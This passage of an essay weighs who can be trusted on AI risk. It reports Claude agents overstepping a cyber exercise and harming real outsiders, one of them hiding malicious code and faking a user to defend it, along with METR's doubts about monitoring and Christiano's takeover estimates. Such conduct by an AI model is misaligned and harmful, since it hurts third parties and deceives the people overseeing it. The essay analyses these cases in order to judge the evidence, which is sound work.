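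Such stories could serve several functions. A company can use them to argue against new rules, and an official can use them to justify waiting. Researchers who study biased software can use them to ask for a larger share of attention. They probably also comfort people, perhaps more reliably than stories of doom or paradise do, because someone who believes them can keep saving for a pension and doesn't have to join anything. Nobody seems to have studied these functions nearly as carefully as those of doom stories. As Merton remarked, sociologists have mostly looked for hidden functions in beliefs they already doubted.

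Companies that warn of catastrophe can also tell reassuring stories. Mowshowitz reproduces a list of complaints against Anthropic by Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate. One concerns a letter to Congress about incidents in which Claude had hacked outsiders. Anthropic wrote that these were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and were not evidence of misaligned goals. It later retreated from the letter, and Amodei agreed that the company could have handled the matter better. Anthropic had an obvious interest in blaming the test's set-up, so the letter by itself should not have reassured anyone. But that interest does not settle whether the set-up was to blame, which one can learn only by examining what the model did.

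If a listener thinks that alarmed people and reassuring people would each make the same claims whether or not those claims were true, hearing them gives the listener no reason to change a prior belief. To get any further, the listener needs evidence that others can check without trusting either side.

### What the machines did

A mathematical proof comes close to the ideal, because a competent reader can check it regardless of who profits from it. By mid-November 2026, systems from OpenAI and Anthropic had produced hundreds of mathematical results in about a month, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. Also in November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR evaluated publicly available models and found, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the abilities that matter for AI research were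 growing fast and becoming harder to measure. Poor measurement is a problem for both sides, because a model too capable for its tests might be slightly better than they can show or much better.

These results seriously weaken the argument that superintelligence is unlikely because machines cannot reason well. However, they bear only on the first part of the doom story, because a system that can prove theorems can still follow instructions.

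Evidence about behaviour comes from incidents such as the one in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) asked the model Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, as was its standard practice then, and the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic uses on its general-release models were off.

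The incident is good evidence that a capable model will sometimes go outside the limits of a task to finish it. It is weaker evidence that models seek power for themselves, because people had given this model its goal, and it took no such action in about four runs in five. The incident would still worry anyone who had assumed that machines stay within their assigned tasks.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

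Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, meaning by pursuing goals that people did not intend. The argument rests on eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities they could use covertly, and that severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour everywhere is very unlikely to exist without the company knowing. The report also lists ways it might be wrong, such as models recognising tests more often than Anthropic believes.

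In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's assessment in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low as of July 2026. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and less on the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had kept out of the public version led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

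If the models are safe mostly because they can't yet do enough harm, this kind of reassurance weakens with each improvement in their abilities. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published two weeks later, agrees that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold for AI that automates research.

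The reviewers were only partly independent. For the October review, they worked solely from Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have vetoed publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. METR saw much more for its larger assessment in November. But much of the evidence that Anthropic then removed could plausibly be read in several ways, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to interpret it.

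A determined debunker could attribute almost any verdict from METR to self-interest. An alarming verdict would make testers seem more necessary, and a reassuring one would keep companies willing to give them access. The reviewers wrote that the risk was probably low but that Anthropic had not shown this, which suits neither interest particularly well. This is a modest reason to think that they were following the evidence.

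### Paul Christiano's warning

Paul Christiano helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains AI on people's ratings of its answers. He heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In November 2026 he gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto over three nights. He began with what he called his most important sentence, that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years. By a takeover he meant that AI systems pursuing their own goals would "call the shots", and that a president who tried to stop them would be as helpless as one person trying to stop the US military. He put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development went as fast as possible, according to Wells (2026) in *Driverless*.

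A week later, he gave shorter-term figures in a podcast interview (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He put the risk over the next year nearer 10 per cent than 1 per cent, and significantly above 10 per cent if developers took no precautions that slowed them down. He also saw perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year on the current path. The figures are at least consistent with each other. A constant risk of about 21 per cent a year compounds to 50 per cent over three years, and a risk that began somewhat lower and then rose could reach the same total. But he did not calculate the figures from data, and nobody else can check them as they would check a proof.

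People can check his reasons more easily. He argues that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping, and that they are learning to exploit the grading. His example appears to be the British cybersecurity test. According to Field, a Claude agent posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. When a human maintainer got in the way, the agent hid what it had done and created a fake user to argue that the code was acceptable.

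Another reason is the risk of theft. Christiano said that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently gained enough access to the systems of both OpenAI and Anthropic to take most of their work on algorithms. If a company slowed down for safety, a thief could use its methods to race ahead. He therefore wants developers to stop improving their training algorithms until their security is better, which he thinks would take months, possibly a year. He also doubts that the companies' methods for assessing risk are mature enough to show when things start to go wrong. METR had reached a similar conclusion about Anthropic. He thinks no current approach to alignment has a better than even chance of keeping a superintelligence under control.

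Needs that the warning might serve are easy to find. Christiano runs an organisation that works on the problem he describes, and alarm makes its work seem more important. But the pause he recommends would hold back the company whose foundation he helps to oversee. He stressed that he was speaking as a private citizen and, according to Constantin, admitted that few people share his view of a pause.

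To debunk him, a critic would also have to show that he would have said much the same whatever had happened. He says that recent events, including the run of mathematical results, changed his mind, and that the danger, once hypothetical, is now severe over the next six to twelve months. That counts somewhat against the critic, though people who already expect a disaster can find confirmation in almost any news. It would be useful to know which results would have lowered his estimate. Someone who gives his word no weight can still ask the two companies to say who got into their systems, what the intruders could have taken, and whether they could do it again.
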